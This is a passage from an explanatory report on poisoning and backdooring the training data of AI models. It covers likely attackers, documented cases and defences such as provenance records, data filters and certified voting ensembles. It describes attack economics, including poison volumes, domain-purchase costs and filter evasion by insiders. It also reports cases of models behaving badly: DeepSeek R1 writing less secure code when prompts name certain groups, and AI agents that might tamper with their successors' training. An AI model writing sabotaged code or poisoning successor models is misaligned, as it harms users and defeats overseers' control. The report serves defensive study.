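Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled teams and a history of sabotaging industrial and nuclear facilities, though they risk retaliation if the victim identifies them. Insiders come next, including people recruited by a foreign intelligence service and executives who can override security controls. Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups are moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, because they could do little more than crudely poison public datasets. They also include AI agents that have developed their own goals and might tamper with the training of their successors. When they wrote, they thought models probably couldn't do this yet but might be able to soon.

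Banerjee and Aarne do not count ordinary criminals among the main threats, because ransomware and data theft pay better. Hershkovitz does include criminals, along with corporate competitors, state-aligned contractors and people with few resources, on the grounds that a few hundred poisoned samples can be enough. Banerjee and Aarne have the better argument, because needing so few samples doesn't give a criminal a reason to prefer poisoning to ransomware. Hershkovitz is more useful on insiders. He writes that employees with a grudge tend to cause conspicuous damage, while those recruited by a state, a rival or a criminal group plant something subtle that lasts. A contractor's employee who wanted to hide badly run clinics would have the same reason to be subtle.

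Both assessments are persuasive in large part because governments now use AI so widely. Banerjee and Aarne cite figures showing that the potential value of the US defence department's AI contracts rose from $269 million in August 2022 to $4.3 billion a year later. The department now uses commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. These models learn partly from public text, so people with no access to the department's networks can still try to influence what its staff read.

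The possible harms vary by setting. In intelligence work, a poisoned model might consistently underestimate what an adversary can do. A drone might work normally until it detected a certain visual marker, then fail to engage the target. Hershkovitz adds emergency response, financial monitoring and public-health surveillance to the settings at risk.

Software is probably the most serious case, because a single coding model can write code for thousands of organisations. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model in 2028 that inserts subtle flaws only into American software, at a rate within the normal range for machine-written code. The developer takes nine months to discover this, and by then nobody can tell which software is safe. The scenario leaves out most of the difficulty of getting poisoned data into training, because it assumes the attackers have stolen employees' credentials and worked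 out how the developer's filters operate. Someone who controls the training doesn't face that difficulty. One person needed between 14 minutes and a few hours to train each of the Linux-kernel backdoors that AISLE planted.

Checking a model's answers may not help much if the person checking relies on the same sources. Hershkovitz notes that human analysts and AI models both draw on Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets, so a falsehood planted there can mislead both. He also argues that a backdoor is useful to an adversary even before it is triggered. A state can plant one in peacetime and save it for a crisis, and meanwhile the other side can't be sure which of its systems to trust.

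### Why many attackers would choose something else

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) cites an estimate that malicious text takes about six months to show up in newly trained models. An attacker who wants money or information within a week has faster methods than poisoning.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on the clinical use of these models, describes prompt injection as often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs told The Stack, a technology news site, that breaking into Google's or OpenAI's training data would be incredibly difficult, and that attackers would find it much easier to poison the outside sources a model retrieves information from.

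Attackers can also target ordinary software. Rotifer, a developer's blog, describes how attackers hid a program that steals login credentials in two versions of LiteLLM, a Python package with 95 million downloads a month. Installing either version was enough to run the program. The attackers didn't need anyone to train a model, or the model to learn a backdoor.

This argument is weaker for well-defended systems. A classified network may have no connection to the web and strict rules about what software it can run. These precautions block many of the easier attacks, but the network may still run a model trained on public text. Poisoning could then be relatively attractive to attackers in some of the places where it would do the most harm.

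The lack of confirmed harm is also limited reassurance, because a backdoor that works properly is hard to notice. It is some evidence that crude attacks on deployed models are not common, since some would misfire in public and investigators would have documented more of them by now. It is much weaker evidence against a few careful attacks by a state that has not yet used its triggers.

### The evidence from real systems

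Hershkovitz presents four representative cases of real-world poisoning, none of which, as he summarises them, involves a hidden trigger. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay taught it to produce racist abuse. The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites and social media accounts, spreads propaganda that AI systems may pick up. The other two come from research. One concerned the manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a dataset of captioned images, and the other altered medical data used to calculate doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Hershkovitz also writes that several recent incidents involving model repositories have been linked to state-aligned contractors, but he does not name the incidents.

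The evidence that the Pravda network has poisoned training data is thin. ExecutiveGov reports that researchers at the Atlantic Council found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network. But a chatbot may have found those sites through web search, so a citation is better evidence about its search tool than about its training. A blogger, ndurner (2025), asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 about several false stories from Russian propaganda, with and without web search, and the models responded correctly. One person's test of two models can't rule out much, especially since, as ndurner points out, some of the stories were newer than the models' training data.

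#### DeepSeek R1 and the jailbreak repository

Banerjee and Aarne's example of a model that has already been attacked is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. They write that Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher, backdoored it by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. They cite the post by Figueroa and Pliny, so the alleged attacker co-wrote their source.

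Pliny is known for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and had published a collection of them for more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. In early 2025, a short prompt mentioning Pliny by name got R1 to drop its restrictions while R1 had no internet access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned this from the collection, but they did not inspect the training data and had no version of R1 trained without the collection for comparison. They offer the prompt's success and a tweet in which Figueroa called the incident data poisoning as confirmation.

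The prompt's success is weak evidence because R1 was easy to jailbreak anyway. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reported a test in which every attempt worked. How much Pliny's prompt should change anyone's mind depends on the ratio

P(prompt works, given poisoning) ÷ P(prompt works, given no poisoning).

If the prompt were certain to work on a poisoned R1 and had a 90% chance of working on an unpoisoned one, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1. Someone who had thought poisoning 50% likely should then think it 53% likely after seeing the prompt work. The 90% is invented, but any high figure gives a similar result.

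Pliny's collection was public, so it or text about it was quite plausibly in R1's training data, but that doesn't show that it caused the behaviour. R1's weights are also public, so anyone can investigate the cause without DeepSeek's cooperation. They can test whether the prompt works equally well with an invented name in place of Pliny's, or whether the model can recite passages from the collection. Without results like these, Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "successfully backdoored" is too strong.

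A similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model probably described prompt injection. Pliny said the jailbreak used the model's search tool to fetch instructions Pliny had put online months earlier. Some observers described this as poisoned training data, but Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack that he would classify it as indirect prompt injection. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories.

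#### DeepSeek's code under political prompts

The evidence in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is much better. The security company tested R1 on 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in its instructions that said whom the code was for. It ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 responses. Another language model graded the code's security, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person also graded.

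With no added phrase, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike ran the raw model with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

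CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%. The increase was 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. Each version of the instructions was used for 250 responses, and by a rough calculation, a gap that large between two such samples would occur by chance about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline, so a few gaps this large would be expected even if the phrases had no effect. Several politically sensitive subjects had a similar effect, which is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

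None of this shows intent. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause could be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in one way unintentionally makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have led it to associate certain names with something negative. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" regulatory compliance, which goes well beyond CrowdStrike's evidence.

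R1's behaviour would also make a poor backdoor, because only just over a quarter of its code for the Tibetan system was vulnerable, and so was about a fifth of its ordinary code. But the risk to a Tibetan utility is the same whether or not anyone intended it. CrowdStrike found the problem by changing a phrase that should have made no difference. Deployers can run the same kind of test, but it works only for triggers they can guess, and CrowdStrike acknowledges that the political ones were fairly easy to anticipate.

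#### Medical misinformation without a trigger

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested how poisoned training data affects language models' medical answers. According to NYU Langone, the team's health system, they simulated an attack by adding false medical text written by AI to the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. The most popular open-source medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study, concludes that such models could compromise patient safety.

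The attack used no trigger, so it didn't plant a backdoor in the sense used here. An attacker of this kind can skip the fourth step, because an ordinary medical question is enough to bring out the false information. This also makes the poison easier to find, since a tester only has to ask about the right subject. The benchmarks still missed it, which is a strong reason not to rely on them, even for poison that isn't hidden. TechSpot notes that the same concern applies to medical misinformation already on the web, so the harm doesn't require an attacker.

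The team also developed a way to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. That figure does not measure how many correct answers the check would wrongly flag. The check also would not help the health agency much, because the agency's model produces an urgency label and makes no medical claim to compare with the graph.

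### What a resilient system has to do

Halving any one of the five probabilities halves the attacker's overall chance, so a defender can begin with whichever is cheapest to reduce. If the health agency managed to halve the last four in the contractor's column, the 15% would fall to about 1%. The measures available to it fall under five functions:

- Prevent: keep poisoned data and tampered models out of the system.
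- Tolerate: train the model so that a small amount of poison has little effect.
- Detect: find signs of a backdoor in the data, the finished model or its behaviour in use.
- Contain: limit what the model can do, so that a payload causes less harm.
- Recover: remove the backdoor or replace the model, and repair the damage it has done.

Banerjee and Aarne group defences under four headings: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring and restricting it in use. These defences are mainly for preventing, detecting and containing an attack. Banerjee and Aarne say less about tolerance, although they suggest buying models from several developers and having the models check each other's work. They say even less about recovery, though their 2028 scenario ends with companies and government agencies rewriting years of software because they can't tell which parts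 are safe.

The health agency would have a smaller version of the same problem. Replacing the model would stop it from mislabeling new reports, but staff would still have to find the urgent ones it had already marked as routine. They can do this only if the agency has kept the original reports and a record of which model version sorted each one.

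## Choosing and filtering the training data

The health agency can read, correct or discard any of its 20,000 case notes, but it cannot see the text used to train the model it downloaded. The model's developer could see that text but had far too much to read. The agency and the developer can take the same precautions to different degrees: select the sources, record where each item came from and when, freeze the dataset and compute its fingerprint, log every later change, filter out suspicious items, and plant known bad samples to test the filter.

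| Step | Developer who pretrains a model | Buyer who only fine-tunes one |
|---|---|---|
| Select sources | Chooses websites, crawls and suppliers | Chooses its own records and suppliers, but not what the model has already learned from |
| Record origins | Stores an address and a time for each download | Stores the author, date and supplier of each record |
| Freeze and fingerprint | Can do this only from the moment of download | Can do this on delivery |
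| Log changes | Has to cover many stages and teams | Has to cover a few scripts |
| Filter | Relies on software, with people reading samples | Can have people read everything the software flags |
| Plant bad samples | Needs thousands to support a claim of very high accuracy | Can learn something useful from a few dozen |

### Selecting sources and recording where data came from

Much of the official advice on the early steps comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends using only authoritative sources as far as possible. The health agency can come close to this with its own records, but authoritative sources don't contain enough text for a developer who needs trillions of tokens.

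The NSA considers ad hoc judgements about which sites to trust inadequate for web-crawled data, and suggests relying on agreement between sites. A developer might accept a picture's caption only if the picture and caption appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This works better for captions and simple facts than for ordinary prose, most of which appears in only one place. Someone who already runs many sites, as the Pravda network does, could also fake the agreement. The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled datasets not to use them for now.

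A buyer has to take the developer's word for what went into a model. The NSA suggests requiring a formal certification that the model is free from known compromised data. This is a weak promise because it covers only known problems, so a developer who had never checked the data could sign it honestly. The guidance also says that developers should ideally describe their filtering methods and supply test results, which would be more informative to a buyer than the certification.

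Once a developer has chosen its sources, it needs to record where each item came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing a stable address and a timestamp for every item of pretraining data. For text written by a model, they also recommend recording which model wrote it. According to the trade publication AI News, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European body ETSI, similarly requires developers who train on public data to document the source address and the time of acquisition.

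A provenance record is mainly useful after something has gone wrong. If a developer learns that a website changed owners in March, the record shows which items came from it afterwards, and the developer can remove them before training the next model. The record does not show whether an item is poisoned, since a poisoned page can have an accurate address and timestamp.

### Freezing the data and logging changes

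The checksums described earlier rely on cryptographic hashes, which act as fingerprints for files. Changing even one letter of a file almost certainly changes its hash. Someone who publishes a dataset as a list of web addresses can include a hash of each item alongside its address. Users then recompute the hash of each item they download and discard any item that doesn't match.

This check stops the split-view attack described earlier, which is otherwise cheap. According to the NSA, an attacker can often buy enough expired web domains to effectively poison a dataset for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 in the case of one collection of captioned images. The check also discards legitimate pages whose owners have corrected a typo, so a user who applies it strictly loses more of the dataset every year.

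Hashes don't protect against frontrunning, because the official snapshot already contains the malicious edit. Wikipedia takes snapshots twice a month at known times, and the NSA proposes that Wikipedia randomise the order in which it copies pages, or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them. Either measure forces an attacker to keep a malicious edit in place for longer, but both depend on reviewers recognising it.

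A web crawl has no earlier trusted version to compare with. The developer can hash its own copy to prove later that nobody has altered it, but the hash can't reveal poison that was already in the first download.

After data is downloaded, software strips out formatting, removes duplicates and cuts long documents into pieces. Anyone who can edit that software can also insert poisoned data. The NSA recommends a signed database that people can only add to. A changed item goes in as a new entry, signed by whoever changed it, and training stops if the database fails its integrity check. Banerjee and Aarne would also require more than one person to approve any change to a dataset.

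They apply the same rule to the filters, since an insider who can't change the data might replace a good filter with a worse one. They would also split the filtering between teams so that no employee knows how all of it works. They admit that this slows people down and could make the filters worse. The health agency might have only one data scientist, so it can't split the work this way, but a second person can still approve changes.

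### What each kind of filter assumes

The simplest filters are rules, such as deleting pages that contain long runs of random characters. Word-frequency filters, which are a little more general, compare how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a reference set, then remove items with words that are far more common in the suspect data. This assumes that the trigger or the payload uses distinctive words often enough to stand out.

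*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was an invented word. The filter caught every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones. It wrongly flagged 3.6% of a separate, clean dataset. A few hundred copies of a phrase would be much harder to spot in a corpus of billions of tokens, where many surnames and misspellings are just as rare.

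Other filters look for text that reads oddly, usually by measuring its perplexity. The gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues are an ideal target for these filters. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines fluent poison in training data offered as a way to improve benchmark scores. In its tests, a perplexity filter set to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean samples caught 2.8% of the poisoned samples on one task and none on two others, while flagging 5% of samples at random would have caught about 5% of the poison.

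The poisoned samples did stand out on two of the three tasks, but because they were more fluent than the clean ones. In a dataset of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned samples and 233 for clean ones. A filter that removed suspiciously fluent text would have done well there, but little better than guessing on a set of exam questions, where the medians were 21 and 25. A second filter, which removed the samples that a partly trained model predicted worst, failed in the same way because the model had learned the poisoned answers better than the clean ones. A defender who doesn't know the poison can't tell whether to remove the samples with the highest scores or the lowest, and removing both discards more clean data.

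#### Outliers in the model's representations

A third approach examines how a model represents each item instead of how the item is worded. While processing a text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A list that represents the whole text is called an embedding, and similar texts tend to have similar embeddings. Activation clustering groups the training items by these numbers and treats a small, separate group as possibly poisoned. It assumes that the poisoned items have similar activations, and that there are enough of them to form a group but too few for that group to look normal.

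A related method, spectral signatures, looks for a direction instead of a group. It subtracts the average embedding r̄ from every item's embedding rᵢ, finds the direction v (a vector of length 1) in which the results vary most, and gives each item the score

sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².

The items with the highest scores are the suspects. This works only if the poison causes much of the variation along v. Suppose that a fraction ε of the items is poisoned and that the poison shifts their embeddings by a distance Δ, in a direction in which clean items hardly vary. The shift adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. If σ² is the largest variance of the clean items in any direction, the poison determines v only when

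ε(1 − ε)Δ² > σ².

If 10% of the data is poisoned, Δ has to be more than about 3.3 times σ, which is plausible for a strong trigger. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on the equivalent of about 155 million documents the length of the poisoned ones. If 250 of those were poisoned, Δ would have to be nearly 800 times σ. A method that works well on a small, heavily poisoned dataset can therefore be useless for pretraining.

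Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, also argue that clustering is unreliable when the poison is sparse or the dataset small, or when most of the data is poisoned. Their alternative gives each item a score of its own. It computes the item's gradient, meaning the change to the parameters that training on the item would call for, in the model's last layer. It then measures whether the gradient is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. If p₁ to p₁₆ are the relative strengths of its 16 strongest directions, adding up to 1, the score is

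−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) ÷ ln 16.

A score near 0 means one direction dominates, and a score of 1 means all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned items to score higher because they train the model on both the ordinary task and the link to the trigger.

They tested this on the open-weight model Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a biblical writing style. They poisoned a tenth of the data. The method caught every poisoned sample in all 16 combinations, while a competing method that clusters gradients missed about a tenth of the poisoned samples on one dataset. On that dataset, though, the published accuracy scores imply that the new method wrongly flagged 8% to 10% of the clean samples. On the other three it wrongly flagged less than 1%.

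The payload in these tests was always a line telling the reader to click on a link, which is nothing like a normal answer to a quiz question. Changing a label from "urgent" to "routine" departs much less from normal output and may leave a weaker trace in the gradient. The method also needs access to a model's weights, so a buyer can use it with an open-weight model but not with one available only through a company's fine-tuning service.

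#### A language model as judge

Developers can also use a language model to check whether each item looks malicious. Draganov and colleagues had a model identify suspicious themes in 1,000 samples and then remove every sample that matched one. This caught all the poison in the standard backdoor dataset but also wrongly flagged 7.8% of the clean dataset, about twice as much as the word-frequency filter did.

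A small judge model can read all the training data with little added computation. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. A judge with 8 billion parameters would therefore add only about 0.05% to the computation required to train a model with 5 trillion parameters.

The bigger weakness is that a judge can only reject data it recognises as bad. A model may miss a flaw in code if it makes the same mistake itself. A document can also contain instructions to the judge, a form of prompt injection. Banerjee and Aarne propose deciding which behaviours would be catastrophic, such as writing insecure code, and looking only for data that could teach them. This narrower task may be more realistic, but they list it as an open problem.

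### How accurate a filter would have to be

Banerjee and Aarne's filter calculation, mentioned in the previous section, uses a simple formula:

tokens the attacker must place = tokens that must survive ÷ (1 − share the filter catches).

The earlier estimate is based on 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, so 287,500 tokens have to survive filtering. If the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to place about 287 million tokens, which is the 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token corpus given earlier. If it catches 99%, about 29 million are enough. The documents used by Souly and colleagues were in fact longer, averaging 1,680 tokens, so 420,000 tokens have to survive. With the 99.9% filter, the attacker then has to place 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus. This correction increases the number of tokens the attacker needs by about half, which hardly changes the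 argument.

False positives matter more. The calculation assumes that the filter never removes clean text, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. A false positive rate of 1%, lower than in either of the tests on clean data above, would remove a trillion clean tokens, or between 2,400 and 3,500 for every poisoned token. That would be too much text to check by hand to see what the filter had caught.

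Filters don't make their mistakes at random. One that looks for strange text will tend to remove computer logs, poetry and rare languages, so the model could become noticeably worse at those, even though a model trained on 99 trillion tokens chosen at random would be about as good as one trained on 100 trillion.

#### Whether a thousand times more poison is still easy to place

The calculation assumes that an attacker who can place 250 documents can also place 250,000 without anyone noticing. Writing that many is easy, since at $1 per million tokens a language model could produce the required 420 million tokens for $420.

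Finding somewhere to put the poisoned text is harder. An attacker could slip an estimated 700 million tokens into Wikipedia, roughly 1,700 times what a simple backdoor requires. A filter that catches 99.9% of the poisoned text would cut that margin to about 1.7 times. The attacker would then need to succeed with about 60% of the edits assumed in that estimate, and Wikipedia's volunteers would surely notice. Buying expired domains would also become more expensive. If costs rose in proportion, the $60 and $1,000 quoted by the NSA would become $60,000 and $1 million, which few attackers other than states could pay.

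A quarter of a million documents with the same trigger are also easier to notice than 250. Removing near-duplicates, which the NSA recommends for other reasons, would catch them if the attacker had barely varied the text. If the filter caught 99.9% of the documents, the discarded text would include 249,750 that contained the same unusual phrase. A developer who compared the discarded text with the rest could find the phrase, search for it in the remaining data and delete the last 250. This wouldn't work if the trigger were a topic or a style of writing, and it requires somebody to study the discarded text instead of deleting it.

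A more serious problem with the formula is that it treats each document's chance of passing the filter as independent, although near-identical documents tend to pass or fail together. An attacker needs only about 250 copies of a poisoned document if its design gets past the filter, but even a million may fail if the filter recognises the design. Knowing how the filter works is therefore more useful to an attacker than producing more documents, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep the details secret. Their calculation probably overstates the danger from outsiders who post material without knowing how the filter works, and understates the danger from an insider who can test documents against it.

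Draganov and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on filters. They found poisoned data that survived all eleven data-level defences they tested, and its effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples in the data rather than their number. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting backdoors that a model learns by generalising from data that contains neither the trigger nor the payload.

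These results make the choice of suppliers more important. When an attack's success depends on the share of data that is poisoned, a developer can reduce the risk by limiting how much of a dataset comes from any one supplier. In May 2025, the NSA recommended a version of this, adding enough clean data to outnumber the poison. Souly and colleagues later reported that clean data did little to dilute the simple backdoors they tested, and Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. A limit on each supplier is still worth having because it also caps the number of poisoned items that one supplier can deliver.

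### Testing a filter with planted samples

Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples that the filter should catch. If they get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. A few dozen samples are enough, because a filter that has dropped from catching nearly everything to catching half will miss some almost immediately.

A developer has to plant many more poisoned samples to show that a filter is as good as its owner claims. If the filter misses a share m of such samples, the chance that it catches all n planted ones is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/m. To be reasonably confident that a filter catches at least 99% of such samples, a developer has to plant about 300 and see it catch every one. A claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000. Even then, the result applies only to poison that resembles the planted samples, so the filter can still miss designs that its developers didn't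 think of.

### The contractor's 2,000 notes

The health agency's problem is smaller and in some ways quite different. The poisoned notes from the contractor's employee would be believable descriptions of urgent incidents, labelled "routine". A perplexity filter would not flag them. The clinics' names appear far more often in these notes than in the rest of the data, but the same would be true of honest notes. Clustering would probably separate the contractor's notes from the agency's simply because different people wrote them.

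The agency could leave out the contractor's notes, but it would lose a tenth of its data, and the model would have few examples from those clinics. A better solution is to keep the descriptions and replace the labels. Staff would read each note without seeing the clinic's name or the original label, and decide how urgent it was. At two minutes per note, this would take about 67 hours. Relabeling removes the payload whatever the trigger is, provided the descriptions have not been falsified.

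If 67 hours is too much, the agency could train a simple classifier on its own 18,000 notes and compare the classifier's predictions with the contractor's labels. The developer of a web-trained model has no such reference data. Suppose 50 of the contractor's notes are poisoned and the classifier is right 90% of the time. It would disagree with about 45 of the poisoned labels and 195 of the honest ones. Staff could read those 240 notes in eight hours, and nearly one in five would be poisoned. About five poisoned notes would remain, far fewer than the 50 to 90 examples that GPT-3.5-turbo needed, although a model that sorts reports might need fewer. The method fails if somebody has also poisoned the agency's own notes.

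Reading a random sample takes even less work, but the chance of including a poisoned note depends on where the sample comes from. If staff read 200 of the contractor's notes, the chance that they see none of the 50 poisoned ones is about 0.5%. If they pick 200 from all 20,000 notes, it is about 60%. Staff also have to notice that a label is wrong, which is easier when they judge the urgency before looking at the label.

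If the agency received these incident reports when they were first written, it can compare its old copies with the contractor's versions to see whether any labels have changed. It can also check labels against later events. For example, a note labelled "routine" is worth rechecking if the patient was in intensive care a day later. Hashing the notes on delivery can reveal later tampering, but not changes an employee made before sending them.

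The agency could also replace the clinics' names with a neutral placeholder, both in the training data and in the reports that the finished model receives. This would disable the most obvious trigger. The agency would have to remove other signs of the contractor too, such as the layout of its forms or a standard opening sentence, because the model could learn to respond to those instead.

To test the reviewers, a colleague could take 60 urgent notes, relabel them "routine" and mix them in with the rest. If the reviewers find all 60, the agency can be reasonably confident that they miss no more than about 5% of notes mislabeled this way. The agency has to restore the original labels before training starts, because 60 wrong labels could be enough to plant a backdoor.

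## Training methods that limit or remove a backdoor

Even after a careful review, a few of the contractor's poisoned notes may remain in the health agency's data. The agency can use training methods that limit the effect of any small group of samples, and can sometimes prove that such a group did not change a particular answer. The proof holds for any trigger, but only for small amounts of poison. Someone whose model already has a backdoor can try to remove it by training the model further or changing its weights directly. These methods are not limited to small amounts of poison, but they offer no proof that the backdoor is gone.

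### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method that most later work on provable protection builds on. It has three steps:

1. Split the training data into k parts that share no samples. A hash function, a fixed rule that looks only at the sample itself, decides which part each sample goes to.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
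3. Show each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

The rule assigns each sample to a part without using the rest of the data, so adding or deleting one sample never moves another. One inserted sample therefore affects one part, one model and at most one vote. For this to hold, training must be exactly repeatable, or the models trained on the untouched parts might change by chance. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the samples in each part and fixing the random numbers used in training.

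Suppose answer c wins with n_c votes, and n_c′ is the number of votes for another answer c′. At worst, each poisoned sample takes a vote from c and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The winner therefore stays the same as long as the attacker makes no more than

r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + [c′ < c])) ÷ 2⌋

insertions and deletions in total. The maximum is over all answers other than c, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The term [c′ < c] deals with ties. Each answer has a number, and the lower number wins a tie, so the term is 1 if c′ has a lower number than c, and 0 otherwise. The result, r, is a robustness certificate: a proof that a prediction cannot change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training samples.

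Inserting or deleting a sample counts as one change. Replacing a sample counts as two, because the original is removed from one part and the altered version may be assigned to another. Changing a label also counts as two, unless the hash function ignores labels, in which case the sample stays in its part and the change counts as one.

The health agency could split its 20,000 notes into 100 parts of about 200 and fine-tune a copy of its model on each. Suppose 80 copies label a new report "urgent" and 20 label it "routine". If "urgent" has the lower number, it wins ties, and the certificate is (80 − 20) ÷ 2 = 30 inserted notes. Thirty changed votes would produce a tie at 50, which "urgent" would win. If "routine" has the lower number, the certificate is (80 − 21) ÷ 2, or 29 after rounding down. Missing an urgent report is the worse mistake, so the agency should give "urgent" the lower number.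 The same vote protects against 15 replaced notes, or 30 relabelled notes if the hash function ignores labels.

The agency doesn't need to know whether its data is clean. If the vote is 80 to 20 after training on the data it has, training on any dataset that differs by at most 30 insertions or deletions would have produced the same answer. That includes the clean dataset, provided the attacker inserted no more than 30 notes. A vote as close as 53 to 47 is a warning, because the certificate then covers only 3 insertions or deletions, and the agency could have a person read reports with votes that close.

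Certificates get smaller as the task gets harder. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of their test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted training images for handwritten digits, 20 for traffic signs, and nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant of the method trains each model on all the images but only its own part's labels. This raised the CIFAR-10 certificate to more than 300 changed labels. The variant might suit the contractor's notes if the attacker falsified only the labels and not the descriptions.

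The standard certificate assumes that a single poisoned sample can flip a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. If 50 poisoned notes were spread at random across the agency's 100 parts, they would reach about 40 parts, more than an 80-to-20 vote can tolerate. But only one or two parts would receive more than two poisoned notes. For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned samples a model is trained on matters more than their proportion, so very few of the models would probably learn the backdoor. Splitting the data gives less protection against poison whose effect depends on its proportion of the data, like that of Draganov and colleagues, because the average proportion in each part stays the same.

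*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) tries to reduce this pessimism for attacks on labels by using information from inside the models to work out the worst case. For example, if flipping any copy's vote took three false labels rather than one, an 80-to-20 vote would withstand about 90 false labels instead of 30.

### Where the certificate stops helping

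Assigning notes by a hash function without regard to source would put about 20 of the contractor's 2,000 notes in each part, so a dishonest contractor could influence all 100 votes. The agency can avoid this by assigning notes by source, with the contractor's notes in ten parts and the agency's own in the other 90. The contractor then controls at most ten votes and cannot overturn a majority of 60 to 40 for "urgent", whatever it does to its notes. But 90 of the copies are trained without any notes from the contractor's clinics and may classify reports from those clinics less accurately.

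The certificate also covers only the data that the agency splits. All 100 copies start from the same downloaded model, so if that model has a backdoor, its trigger could affect every copy at once. The vote on an urgent report might then be 100 to 0 for "routine", with a certificate of 49. The certificate would be correct, since inserting or deleting up to 49 case notes would not change the result, but the urgent report would still be labelled routine. Voting between models from separate suppliers addresses this problem, though without a comparable proof.

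A developer could in principle split the pretraining data as well, but each part would be too small to train a large model. Certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents takes about 500 models, even if they all agree. A five-hundredth of the data for Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model is 520 million tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters. The attacker could then write another 250 documents with almost no effort, and the developer would need twice as many models, each half as large.

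### Certificates for generated text

Voting suits models that sort reports using a short list of labels. Generated text is harder to certify because the number of possible outputs is enormous and many differences between them are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. An output is stable if an attacker who makes a given number of changes to the training data cannot alter any of the output, and valid if the attacker cannot turn it into one of a specified set of harmful outputs.

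Guaranteeing that an agent's action stays valid can be much easier than guaranteeing that it stays the same. Suppose 100 models vote on an agent's next action. Fifty choose to read a file, 30 to list a folder, 15 to run a search and five to delete the file. An attacker needs to change only 11 votes to make listing the folder win by 41 to 39. To make deletion win, the attacker must change 24 votes, taking 22 from reading and two from listing, which leaves those actions with 28 each and deletion with 29. So 23 or fewer poisoned samples cannot make the agent delete the file.

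Each token depends on those before it, so a certificate for the tenth token is of little use if an attacker can change the second. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify either sequences of tokens, which gives tight guarantees but is slow, or whole phrases, which is faster but can give weaker guarantees. They also certify conversations with several turns, in which an attacker has to maintain the change from one turn to the next.

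They certified that an agent's tool calls (its requests to other software) stay valid when up to 0.5% of the training data is changed. For models trained on people's comparisons of answers, they certified that stretches of eight tokens, shorter than most sentences, stay stable. In another result, more than 90% of outputs stayed valid over 20 or more tokens with nine poisoned samples. The 0.5% does not carry over to larger datasets, because the number of changed examples a certificate covers can never exceed about half the number of models, however much data there is.

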